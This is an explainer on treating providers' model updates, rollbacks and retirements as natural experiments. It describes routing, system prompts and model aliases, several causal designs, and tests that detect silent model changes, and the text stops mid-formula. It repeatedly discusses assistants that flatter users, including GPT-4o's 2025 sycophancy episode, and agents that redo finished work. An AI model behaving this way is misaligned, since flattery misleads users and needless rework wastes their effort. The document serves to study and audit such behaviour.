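# Unannounced AI model updates and retirements as natural experiments on deployed behavior

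## What providers change when they change a deployed model

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run AI models as online services and keep changing them long after launch. They retrain models, replace them, reword hidden instructions, send some requests to a different model than usual, and withdraw models that people still use. They announce some of these changes in advance and explain others only after users complain. These changes may help researchers study why models behave as they do. For example, if a chat assistant flatters its users or a coding agent keeps redoing finished work, researchers can check whether the behavior continues after the provider changes something, and consider what that shows about the cause.

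Providers usually change less of a deployed model than a before-and-after comparison suggests. What people call "the model" is a set of connected software components, and the provider can alter any of them. The central component is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which change when the provider retrains the model but not when it edits a prompt. A model version is one particular set of weights released under a name, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The deployment setting is everything around the weights that shapes behavior, and it includes most of the components.

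### One request, link by link

The model name a user picks in ChatGPT does not fully identify the model that answers. In October 2026, "GPT-6" covered three models: according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus, Pro and business customers got GPT-6 Sol, Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option ran on GPT-6 Astra. A provider can also change a model without changing its name. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a revised GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) presented the revised model as more reliable with facts, and 9to5Mac reported that the revision reached only the model behind regular ChatGPT conversations.

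Developers can specify a model more exactly because they send requests through the API, a programming interface that bypasses the consumer product. They can request a snapshot, a dated model version that the provider says it will not change, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or an alias, a name that the provider can point to a different version at any time. In *Chat Latest*, OpenAI promises to regularly update the model behind one current alias, chat-latest. OpenAI pointed the alias to a different model on August 6 and again on October 7, 2026. The two *Changelog* entries identify which users' ChatGPT model the alias now matches, but list no difference in behavior.

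A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which also has no date, is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's changelog adds to the confusion by calling chat-latest a "snapshot". Developers also can't always tell when an alias started pointing to a different snapshot. One asked on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, when gpt-4o had started pointing to the August 2024 snapshot.

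Providers can also change routing, so that the product sends a request to a model other than the one the user chose. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, whatever the user had selected. Later that month, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Providers also reroute requests because of limited capacity. Since March 2026, paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking have been switched to GPT-5.4 mini, which is not on the menu, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. At least as of October 2025, users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT, but they had little reason to ask unless they suspected a switch.

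The product adds text to a user's question before the model processes it. Some of this text is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's messages and that users usually can't see. OpenAI can change an assistant's manner in an afternoon by editing this prompt, without any training. In January 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what it called a system prompt update. Memory adds more text, drawn from the user's earlier chats and files, so two people who type the same question may be giving the model quite different inputs. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reported that in May 2026 OpenAI began showing users which past chats and files had gone into an answer.

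Providers also change a model's weights by training it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process in unusual detail. The company takes a base model and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write responses, scores them with reward signals for correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Staff test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them into one updated model. GPT-4o went through five major updates of this kind in its first year. Users see the new behavior and perhaps a release note, but they can't inspect the weights, which stay on the company's servers.

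A provider can change a model's sampling settings and reasoning effort without changing its weights. The model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and sampling settings such as temperature determine how often the system picks a fragment other than the most likely one. Reasoning effort sets how long the model works before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by accident and restored it on February 4, so for 25 days users who chose Extended got less thinking time under the same label.

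Outsiders used to be able to hold some of these settings constant themselves, at least through the API, but that is getting harder. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or return the probabilities of its words. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. A researcher who wants to keep sampling the same across a change now has to trust the provider to do it.

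Providers can also change the software that serves the model. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers, and its *Changelog* stated that the weights had not changed. Users could notice the speedup but had no way to confirm that the weights were the same.

If a request calls for action, the model may output an instruction to use a tool, such as one that searches the web, runs code or edits a file. A harness carries out the instruction, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle, while managing the model's context, tools and settings. Claude Code, the program through which Anthropic's models work as coding agents, is a harness. Users notice when a tool disappears, as when OpenAI removed canvas, its workspace for writing and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. They are less likely to notice a bug in the software around the model. On September 25,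 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding, the conversion of pictures into input for the model, that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The company advised developers to rerun their evaluations. Tests of image understanding run before the fix may have measured the effects of the bug as well as the models' abilities.

Finally, providers can change the filters around a model. Separate classifiers can check the model's output and block it. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra during agent work, and its checks can stop a conversation for review. Users can see that a conversation has been stopped, but if OpenAI slightly raises or lowers a filter's threshold, they can notice only that the model seems a little more or less willing to comply than it was the week before.

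A developer who pins a model snapshot keeps the same weights, but other parts of the system can still change. Anthropic commits to leaving the weights behind a given model ID unchanged, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, with minor effects on behavior. It tells developers that when a stable ID starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause, though an outsider cannot easily check this judgment.

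### Rollback, deprecation, retirement

A rollback restores an earlier model version or setting after a change. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its reasoning model o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week before, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's responses, and a user would not have expected that side effect from the stated aim.

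Deprecation is a provider's notice that it will withdraw a model, and retirement is the withdrawal itself. Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.1 on June 5, 2026 and retired it on August 5. The model still answered requests between those dates, but requests to it failed after retirement. Terms vary slightly between companies. OpenAI uses "shutdown" where Anthropic uses "retirement". Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* has used "deprecated" for a model that is closed to new customers.

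A provider can also retire a model from one product while keeping it available in another. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date, but the model's dated snapshots kept working in the API. OpenAI didn't deprecate those until October 14, with a shutdown date of January 14, 2027. Provider policies give API customers longer notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, though preview models may get as little as two weeks, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* points out that people who use only the app don't see most of these stages.

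Retiring a model can also change which model a user is talking to partway through a conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing chats continued on the corresponding newer model, so the conversation history stayed the same while the weights changed. Few researchers could arrange this for a large population of real users, which is one reason provider changes attract them.

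### Why a provider's change can serve as an experiment

A natural experiment is a change that someone outside a study makes for their own reasons, and that lets researchers compare outcomes almost as if they had assigned the change themselves. If someone tired of flattery switches to a blunter assistant and then reports less flattery, the cause may be the new assistant, or the person may have started asking for criticism. When the provider replaces the model for everyone on the same day, the second explanation is much less plausible, because users did not choose the timing.

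A before-and-after comparison is stronger when some users don't receive the update. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to give more concise and less flattering answers to users on the Free and Go plans and to signed-out users. The main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro did not change, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's notices. A researcher with samples of answers from before and after the update could test whether flattery fell more on the updated plans than on Plus and Pro. News events and seasonal habits would affect all the plans, so they would explain less of any difference.

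Even this case has two confounds. The Free and Go plans ran on Luna while Plus and Pro ran on Sol, so the groups already differed in both their models and their users before the update. The update also shortened answers, which left less room for compliments, so it is hard to tell whether flattery fell for any reason other than length.

Providers routinely change several parts of a deployed system together, and they have good reasons to. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company spends time before each release adapting its harness to the new model, so new weights and harness changes tend to arrive on the same day. A single update can also combine several changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for April 25, 2025 describe the GPT-4o update that soon became notorious for flattery as a change to when the model saved memories, together with better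 problem-solving in science and mathematics. Even changes that arrive separately can be hard to tell apart. Three unrelated faults in Claude Code in the spring of 2026 affected different users on different dates, and in the aggregate they looked like one broad decline.

The timing of changes is a subtler difficulty because providers, not users, choose it, often in response to the behavior under study. OpenAI withdrew the o4-mini update because content flags had gone up. If part of that rise was due to chance, flags would have fallen somewhat even without the rollback, and a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the rollback's effect.

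The most common defect in these natural experiments is that nobody recorded how the model behaved before the change. A researcher who hears of a change afterward can study the new behavior, but often has neither saved outputs nor access to the old version for comparison. Developers could use ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o through an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, until OpenAI removed it on February 17, 2026. OpenAI had introduced the alias as continuously updated, a description the journalist Andrew Tarantola quoted while complaining that the company would not explain what was new. Wu found that OpenAI never issued a dated snapshot of GPT-4o after November 2024, so researchers can no longer test what people observed in later versions. Users had anticipated this problem with other models. A *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum asked for a dated snapshot of the non-reasoning GPT-5 so that published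 results would remain testable. The request allowed for the system prompt to stay secret as long as it did not change. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

### Three candidate sources of bad behavior

A deployed assistant may misbehave because of its weights, if training has made the behavior likely across many prompts and products. The cause may also be the deployment setting, such as a badly written line in the system prompt, a memory feature that gives the model too much of the user's own opinion, or a harness that discards notes the model needs. These causes can combine. If a behavior disappears when engineers delete one line of a prompt, that line contributed to it, but a model with different weights might have handled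 the same line without trouble.

The remaining candidate is provider incentives, the commercial and organizational pressures that shape what a company trains for, measures and ships. Incentives can affect users only through the weights or the setting. For example, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal can push the weights toward agreeing with users, because people sometimes approve of an answer for agreeing with them. The shorter thinking times of January 2026 came from a change to the setting, made because users liked speed.

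The effect of incentives is hard to test by replacing a model, because the people who train the company's replacement have much the same targets and measures of success. If the bad behavior survives, the setting may be responsible, the incentives may have produced it again, or both models may have learned it from shared training data. If it disappears, the incentives may still be there and be causing different bad behavior. Outsiders therefore learn about incentives mostly from the companies' own explanations, as with the ratings and the thinking times, and can do little to check how complete those explanations are.

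## How a model change can separate the model from its setting

The weights and the deployment setting both affect how often an assistant flatters its users, so a researcher who wants to know which one is responsible needs to vary them separately. Y(m, s) denotes a measurement of the behavior, such as the percentage of replies that flatter the user, for model version m in deployment setting s. An old and a new version of each give four combinations. Epidemiologists use the same layout for drugs. For example, a teaching handout from UC Davis lists the four outcomes for a patient who might take aspirin, a blood pressure drug, both or neither. Each is a potential outcome, the result that would follow if someone set both factors that way, whether or not anyone does.

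### An invented example

Suppose a provider puts a new model behind a chat assistant, finds that it flatters people, and patches the system prompt to discourage this. Nothing else changes. These are invented rates of flattering replies for the four combinations:

| | Old prompt | Patched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 8% |
| New model | 40% | 25% |

The model effect is the change in Y when only the model changes, Y(new, s) − Y(old, s). It is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points under the old prompt and 25 − 8 = 17 points under the patched prompt. The setting effect is the change in Y when only the prompt changes, Y(m, patched) − Y(m, old). It is −2 points for the old model, which had little flattery to remove, and −15 points for the new one.

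The interaction is how much one factor's effect changes when the other factor changes. Here the model effect goes from 30 points to 17, so the interaction is −13. The setting effects give the same number, since −15 − (−2) = −13. If the interaction were zero, the new model would add the same number of points under either prompt, and a researcher could report one model effect. In this example, the model effect is either 30 or 17 points, depending on the prompt.

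Dividing the blame between the model and the prompt doesn't help, because the separate shares don't add up to the combined effect. When the new model runs under the old prompt, 40% of replies flatter users. Restoring the old model would remove 75% of that flattery (30 of the 40 points), and patching the prompt would remove 37.5% (15 points). The shares add up to 112.5%, but doing both would remove only 80%. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes a similar problem in cancer research, using a case with two exposures that never occur in the same person. One accounts for 16.7% of cancers and the other for 37.5%, but together they account for about 44.5%, which is less than the sum.

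The geneticist Lewontin (1974), in *Annotation*, objected to this kind of division in arguments about genes and environment. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it absurd to ask how much of the wall each built. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts this for single cases but notes that one factor may still account for more of the variation across a population. By the same reasoning, a researcher with many models and many prompts could ask whether flattery varies more from model to model or from prompt to prompt, though one update to one product can't answer that question.

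The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. As *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* explains, researchers can measure an effect as a difference or as a ratio. In the invented example, the new model flatters 4 times as often as the old one under the old prompt and about 3.1 times as often under the patched prompt. If the old model had flattered in 6.25% of replies under the patched prompt, the ratio would be 4 under both prompts. There would then be no interaction on the ratio scale, but an interaction of about −11 points on the difference scale. Publishing all four rates is safer when they are available.

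A real update tends to show outsiders only two of the four combinations of model (old or new) and prompt (original or patched). If the provider changed the model and left the prompt alone, for example, outsiders would see the rate of flattery rise from 10% to 40%. If it released the new model and the patched prompt on the same day, they would see a rise from 10% to 25%. That 15-point rise could be +30 points from the model and −15 from the prompt, or −2 from the prompt and +17 from the model, depending on which change is assumed to come first. Even if the patch came a few weeks after the new model, outsiders would see only three combinations, because the provider would never deploy the old model with the patched prompt.

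Software has one advantage over medicine here. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, point out that researchers observe only one potential outcome for each person or place they study, because it either received the treatment or did not. Someone with both model snapshots and both prompts could put the same questions to all four combinations and observe every result. But outsiders often lack the prompts, and after a retirement they may lack the old model too, so they have to infer the missing results from events.

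### Before and after

The simplest way to separate the model's effect from that of its setting is to measure the behavior before and after the provider replaces the model. To attribute any difference to the new model, the researcher must assume that the behavior would otherwise have stayed the same. Suppose the rate of flattery was 6%, 8% and 10% in the three weeks before an update and 12% in the week after. The last figure is 4 points above the earlier average, but the rate was already rising by 2 points a week and would have reached 12% anyway if that trend had continued.

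A researcher with a longer record can estimate the earlier trend and assume that it would have continued. Statisticians call this an interrupted time series, and its standard form is

Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·X + b3·T·X

where T is time and X is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The coefficient b1 is the earlier trend, b2 captures a jump in level and b3 a change in slope. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on January 10, 2005. Using 59 months of hospital records, they estimate that admissions for acute coronary events were about 11% lower after the ban than the earlier trend predicted. They also note that Italian hospitals had been gradually adopting a new diagnostic test since 2000, which could have affected the count.

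Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what shape of effect to expect, because choosing it after seeing the data makes them more likely to mistake noise for an effect. New weights could plausibly increase flattery immediately, while an effect that depends on the product's memory of past chats would probably build up over weeks.

A before-and-after comparison can be persuasive when the effect is large and quick and researchers have checked the obvious alternative explanations. Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Experiments*, give the example of Sri Lanka's 1995 ban on importing pesticides commonly used in suicide. Suicides by self-poisoning fell by half, suicides by other methods barely rose, and neither changes in how officials recorded deaths nor wider economic and political trends explained the drop.

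### Undoing the change

In a reversal design, someone makes a change and later undoes it. Suppose flattery rises from 10% to 40% when the new model arrives and returns to about 10% when the old one comes back. Any other cause would have to start and stop at about the same times as the new model, and few news events or seasonal habits do. Providers create this design whenever they roll back an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

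Psychologists often use reversals to study a single patient. They write A for a period without the treatment and B for a period with it. Each switch gives them one chance to see the effect, so an AB study has one chance, ABA has two and ABAB has three (Tanious and Onghena, 2019, *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*). According to *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*, professional guidelines require researchers to show the effect at least three times. A model update followed by a rollback is an ABA sequence, so it gives researchers only two chances, and a provider is unlikely to bring back a faulty model for a third.

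To estimate the effect, a researcher can average the two outer periods and compare the result with the middle one. If the periods are evenly spaced, this also cancels a steady trend, because the first period is as far below the trend's midpoint as the last is above it. If they are unevenly spaced, the researcher has to account for the trend separately. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied the suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that became unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. Developers had Fable 5 for only three days before the suspension, but the study covered two weeks after its return, so Hua repeated the regression with a trend term.

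A reversal works best if undoing the change removes the effect, but sometimes the effect persists. Tanious and Onghena reanalyze the case of a 35-year-old woman with a brain injury whose therapists alternated between standard occupational therapy and a newer approach. Her task performance averaged about 30% under the standard therapy and 64% under the newer one. It fell only to 54% when the therapists returned to the standard therapy, then rose to 86% when they resumed the newer one. She may have kept some of what she had learned, or she may have been recovering anyway. Without the last period, it would be hard to tell how much the newer therapy had helped.

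A restored model has the same weights as before, but its users have changed in the meantime. After a month of encouragement from a flattering assistant, a user may write differently to the restored model, and the product may have saved some of the earlier conversations to memory. The provider may also restore the old model but keep the patched prompt. In the invented example, flattery would then settle at 8%, and someone who mistook that for the old baseline would slightly overstate the model effect under the old prompt.

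### Comparing with people who kept the old model

If some users keep the old model, their experience suggests what would have happened to everyone else without the update. Difference-in-differences uses them as a comparison group:

Effect = (updated group after − updated group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose flattery rises from 20% to 36% among users who receive a new model and from 15% to 19% among users who don't. The estimated effect of the new model is (36 − 20) − (19 − 15) = 12 points. The 4-point rise in the comparison group implies that flattery in the updated group would have risen from 20% to 24% without the new model, perhaps because more people were asking for reassurance that month.

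Craig and colleagues describe a study that used this method in Oregon, which failed to agree on a budget in 2003 and laid off more than a third of its traffic police. The researchers compared road deaths there with those in two neighboring states that had no such layoffs. After allowing for the weather and the number of young drivers, they estimated that less policing raised deaths by 12% to 14%.

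The main assumption is parallel trends, meaning that the gap between the groups would have stayed the same without the change, even if they started at different levels. In the example, users who received the new model already saw 5 points more flattery than the others before the update, which is fine as long as the gap would have stayed at 5. The estimate also depends on whether the trends are assumed to be parallel in percentage points or in proportion. If flattery would have grown in both groups by the same proportion as the comparison group's rise from 15% to 19%, the updated group would have reached about 25% without the new model, and the estimated effect would be about 11 points instead of 12.

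Researchers often check whether the gap was stable before the change. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often miss real differences, especially with little data, and that selecting studies that pass can itself introduce bias. They describe an alternative, which is to assume that the groups drifted apart no more after the change than they ever had before it, and to report the range of effects consistent with that assumption. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) instead proposes projecting the gap's earlier path forward. If the gap had widened from 1 point to 3 and then 5, the researcher would expect 7 next. This requires several measurements from before the update, which outsiders often don't have.

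Roth and colleagues list two further assumptions. The update must have no effect before it arrives, and it must not affect the comparison group. Both can fail for AI products. A user who hears that a model will retire in two weeks may start moving work elsewhere immediately, and a colleague may pass on advice from the new model to a user who still has the old one.

Even when all of these assumptions hold, the method estimates only the effect of whatever the provider changed, on the people who received the change, in the settings they used. It doesn't fill in the table of models and prompts. If the updated group ran under the old prompt, the result is little evidence of what the new model would do under a patched prompt. If the provider changed the weights and the prompt together for that group, the estimate combines the effects of both.

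Many updates leave no comparison group. Tribbia (2026), who works at Google, notes in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* that companies often release a new model to everyone at once and dislike the expense of keeping some users on an old one. Tribbia suggests comparing users of the same version who do different tasks. If a new model improves more at coding than at fiction, people who mostly write code receive a bigger improvement than novelists, and a researcher can test whether their use of the product also increases more. The method recovered 81% to 88% of a known effect before a correction for measurement error, but only in simulated data. With real users, it would fail if programmers were already increasing their use faster than novelists for another reason.

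### What can go wrong

Other changes bundled with a model change threaten all three designs. Hua could compare the same developers with and without Fable 5, but losing the model may also have changed their speed and usage limits, so the study estimates the overall effect of losing access. Changes can also coincide by accident, as when one of the study's model upgrades came out while a fault in Claude Code was degrading the results of both the old and new models.

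Differences in capability cause a related problem. A new model that follows instructions better may act on a badly written line in the prompt that the old one mostly ignored. Flattery then rises even though training has not made the new model more inclined to flatter by default. Prompts that developers tuned to the old model can also make the new one look worse than it is. An instruction to be warmer, added to correct a blunt model, may make a warm one gush. Both problems are interactions between model and prompt, and testing each model with more than one prompt would help expose them.

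A staggered rollout, in which users receive an update on different dates, gives researchers more comparisons, but comparisons with users who already have the update can mislead. Suppose an update raises flattery to 10 points above its old level in a user's first week and 25 points above it in the second, because saved memories give the model more to flatter. One group gets the update in week one and another in week two. During week two, flattery rises by 15 points in the first group and by 10 in the second. A researcher who uses the first group as the baseline will conclude that the update reduced flattery by 5 points, even though it increased flattery in both groups.

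Economists call these "forbidden comparisons", and Roth and colleagues explain that a common regression method makes them automatically. Newer methods compare users who have received the update only with users who have not yet received it. To use these methods, a researcher needs to know when each user received the update, but an outsider usually knows only when the rollout began.

Users also change what they do after an update. They may give a better coding model harder problems, so its failure rate rises even though it is more capable. They may also do more of whatever it is good at. Tribbia therefore uses each person's mix of tasks from before the update. In the simulation, using their current mix instead recovered only 62% of the true effect.

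Some users leave after a model change, which can shift the average rate of a behavior even if nobody who stays gets a different answer. If an assistant flatters people seeking emotional support in 30% of its replies and programmers in 10%, and the two groups send equal numbers of messages, the overall rate is 20%. If half the people seeking support then leave, the rate falls to about 17%. A researcher can avoid this problem by sending the same questions to both models, though the answers may not reflect how the models behave with real users in long conversations.

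Other users keep their accounts but ignore the new model. Hua found that Fable 5 users named it in 82% of their code submissions in the three days before the suspension but in only 27% after access returned. This makes the effect of having access to a model smaller than the effect of using it. Craig and colleagues describe a correction that divides the effect of access by the share of people with access who use the model. If access raises an outcome by 3 points on average and 30% of people use the model, the effect on those users is 10 points, assuming that access has no effect on everyone else.

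News coverage can affect behavior too. In *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) mention a study of a sugary drinks tax in Barbados that tested whether the public debate had itself reduced purchases. Articles about a flattering chatbot could likewise make people notice compliments they would otherwise have ignored. Complaints would then rise in both the updated group and the comparison group, even if the model's replies had not changed. Samples of the replies are better evidence than complaints, though news can also change what people ask.

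Finally, a real change may not show up in the outcome that researchers measure. Hua measured whether developers merged code into a project within a week of submitting it. Developers who upgraded were already merging about 94.5% of their submissions, so a better model could raise the rate by at most 5.5 points. Small samples can also hide a real change. If a researcher collects 100 replies before an update and 100 after, and flattery rises from 10% to 15%, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 14. That sample is too small to support a claim that flattery did not change.

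### When the behavior stops, and when it persists

Suppose a researcher has dealt with these problems and is confident that only the model changed. If the behavior stops, the old model was necessary for it in that setting, because the same setting did not produce it with the new model. But the setting may have been necessary too. For example, a system prompt might tell an assistant to encourage users' plans. The old model praises terrible business ideas, while the new one is encouraging but points out the risks. Replacing the model stopped the praise, but deleting the instruction might have too.

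Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, discuss a definition of synergism that fits this case, in which an effect sometimes occurs only when two risk factors are both present. Outsiders who see only the replacement can't tell whether the praise required both the old model and the line, because they never see the old model without the line. If the provider keeps the line in the prompt because the new model handles it well, the praise may return with the next model.

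When a behavior is measured as a rate, the model can be necessary for only part of it. In the invented example, going back to the old model under the old prompt cuts the flattery rate from 40% to 10%, so the new model was necessary for most of the flattery but not for the 10% that the old model also produces.

If the behavior persists after the model changes, the differences between the two versions were not necessary to produce it. The cause may be the setting, a flaw that both models share from training, or a separate flaw in each. Persistence is therefore weak evidence that the model is not the cause, especially when the new version is a light revision of the old one.

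The best next step is to keep the model and change the setting. If an agent keeps redoing finished work under two models but stops when engineers fix how its harness saves notes, the faulty harness was necessary to the problem. Testing another company's model in the same setting could also help. If that model behaves well, the setting alone is not enough to cause the problem, and it becomes more likely that the first two models share a flaw. If it misbehaves too, the setting becomes a more likely cause, though companies train on some of the same kinds of data, so their models may also share flaws.

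### Why provider incentives remain untested

The provider's incentives, i, affect both the model and its setting, so we can write the outcome as Y(m(i), s(i)). When a company replaces one of its models with another, m changes but i stays much the same, so a researcher can't estimate the effect of incentives from the comparison.

Suppose a company rewards both its old and its new model for replies that users rate highly. The old model flatters users in 10% of its replies, and the new one does so in 40%. The 30-point difference measures the effect of replacing the old model with the new one, but not how much of either model's flattery the ratings caused. The ratings could have caused all of it in both models, or very little, and the difference would still be 30 points.

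The company could test the effect of user ratings directly by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether ratings count toward the reward, and running both in the same setting. Outsiders can't do this. They could look for a date when a company changed how it used ratings, but it would probably have changed other parts of training at the same time. They could also compare models from two companies with different incentives, but the models would also differ in data, training methods and users. The relevant incentive may not even differ, since companies competing for the same users may all benefit from an assistant that people enjoy talking to.

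## How outsiders find out that a model has changed

Every comparison in the previous section needs a date for the change and measurements from before it. The simplest sources for the date are the provider's release notes and retirement schedules. OpenAI emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire. Its API can also return a model's shutdown date, so a researcher can write a program that checks daily for upcoming shutdowns.

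Release notes are less dependable than retirement schedules. OpenAI's entry for the January 2026 cut in thinking time is dated more than three weeks after the cut took effect. Notes can also be too vague to test. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) remarked that the release notes amounted to a single tweet. An OpenAI help page did list improvements, including a more intuitive and collaborative feel and fewer emojis. An outsider could count emojis but would struggle to measure most of the other improvements.

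### The missing GPT-4o snapshot

OpenAI never issued a dated version of that update, so developers could reach it only through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. The company had planned to bring the improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks", but its retirement lists, including *Deprecations*, contain no dated snapshot of the general text model later than November 2024. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *New Update to ( gpt-4o-2025-03-26 ) is not available on dashboard?*, guessed that the flattery problem of April 2025 had derailed the plan.

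OpenAI gave developers 91 days' notice before it removed the alias on February 17, 2026, four days after it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite users' protests. It recommended another alias, gpt-5.1-chat-latest, as the replacement, and shut that down too in July 2026. The November 2024 snapshot predates the updates that people later argued about, so anyone who wants to check a claim about GPT-4o's behavior in 2025 has to rely on replies that someone saved at the time. Only OpenAI could run the 2025 versions again, if it kept the weights.

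A notice period gives researchers time to collect such replies. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice for specialized variants, such as chat and coding versions, though it can shorten any of its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. It advises developers to send representative requests to both the old and the new model before they switch. A researcher who does this can keep the outputs as a baseline. Some developers may also be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. Anthropic has promised to preserve retired models' weights, which keeps later testing possible, but only for people Anthropic gives access to.

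When a provider doesn't announce a change, outsiders have to compare the model's outputs over time to find it. Sampling makes outputs vary even when the model hasn't changed, so outsiders need a statistical test to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

### Comparing two samples of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The researcher collects many replies to a set of prompts from a reference version of the model, then collects replies to the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, from the API under test. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the reference can be a copy on the researcher's own computer. For a closed model such as Claude, the reference has to be the same API at an earlier date, so someone must have saved replies before the change.

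The test then asks whether replies from different samples resemble each other less than replies from the same sample do. Gao and colleagues measure this with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two replies from the reference, q and q′ are two replies from the API, and E is an average over many such pairs. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two replies are. The researchers got the best results from a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, the fragment of text a model writes in one step. Pairs of replies to different prompts score zero.

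Suppose that two replies from the reference match at 12% of positions on average, two replies from the API match at 14%, and a reply from the reference and a reply from the API match at 11%. The MMD is 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.04. If both samples came from the same distribution, the three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the MMD would be close to zero.

To check whether 0.04 is larger than chance would produce, the researcher can use a permutation test. The researcher pools all the replies, shuffles them, splits them into two new samples of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. After a shuffle, any difference between the samples is due to chance. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an MMD of 0.04 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the researcher can reasonably conclude that the API and the reference differ. When reference replies are easy to produce, the researcher can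 instead draw both samples from the reference many times and see how large the MMD gets by chance.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. Some models were quantized, meaning their weights were stored at lower precision to save money, and others carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With an average of 10 replies to each of 25 prompts, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a mild form of quantization called fp16. It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training was on computer code and the test prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages. Retraining a model for one purpose can therefore change its replies to unrelated prompts, which helps outsiders detect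 a change without knowing what the provider did.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one of four open-weight Llama models from Meta, served by one of nine companies. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave replies that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Most of the audits cost well under a dollar.

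An endpoint could also fail because the company quantized the weights or mishandled a sampling setting, so these results don't show that 11 endpoints were running the wrong model. Together AI disclosed that it used quantization, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

The kernel determines which changes the test can find. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same distance to agents, using a kernel that counts two responses as a match only if they came from the same prompt template and chose the same option, such as a particular tool. With enough samples, the test could detect that a coding agent has started searching the web in situations where it used to run code, even if its prose reads the same.

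### Reading the probabilities behind one token

Comparing whole replies every hour across hundreds of endpoints is too expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method. Some APIs return the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. The researchers send the single letter "x" as a prompt, ask for one token in reply and record these log probabilities.

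The numbers fluctuate a little even when the provider changes nothing, because a server processes many users' requests together and may send successive requests to different machines. The researchers therefore repeat the query and average the log probability of each token. Their test statistic is the average distance between the means from two periods:

S = (1/n) · Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

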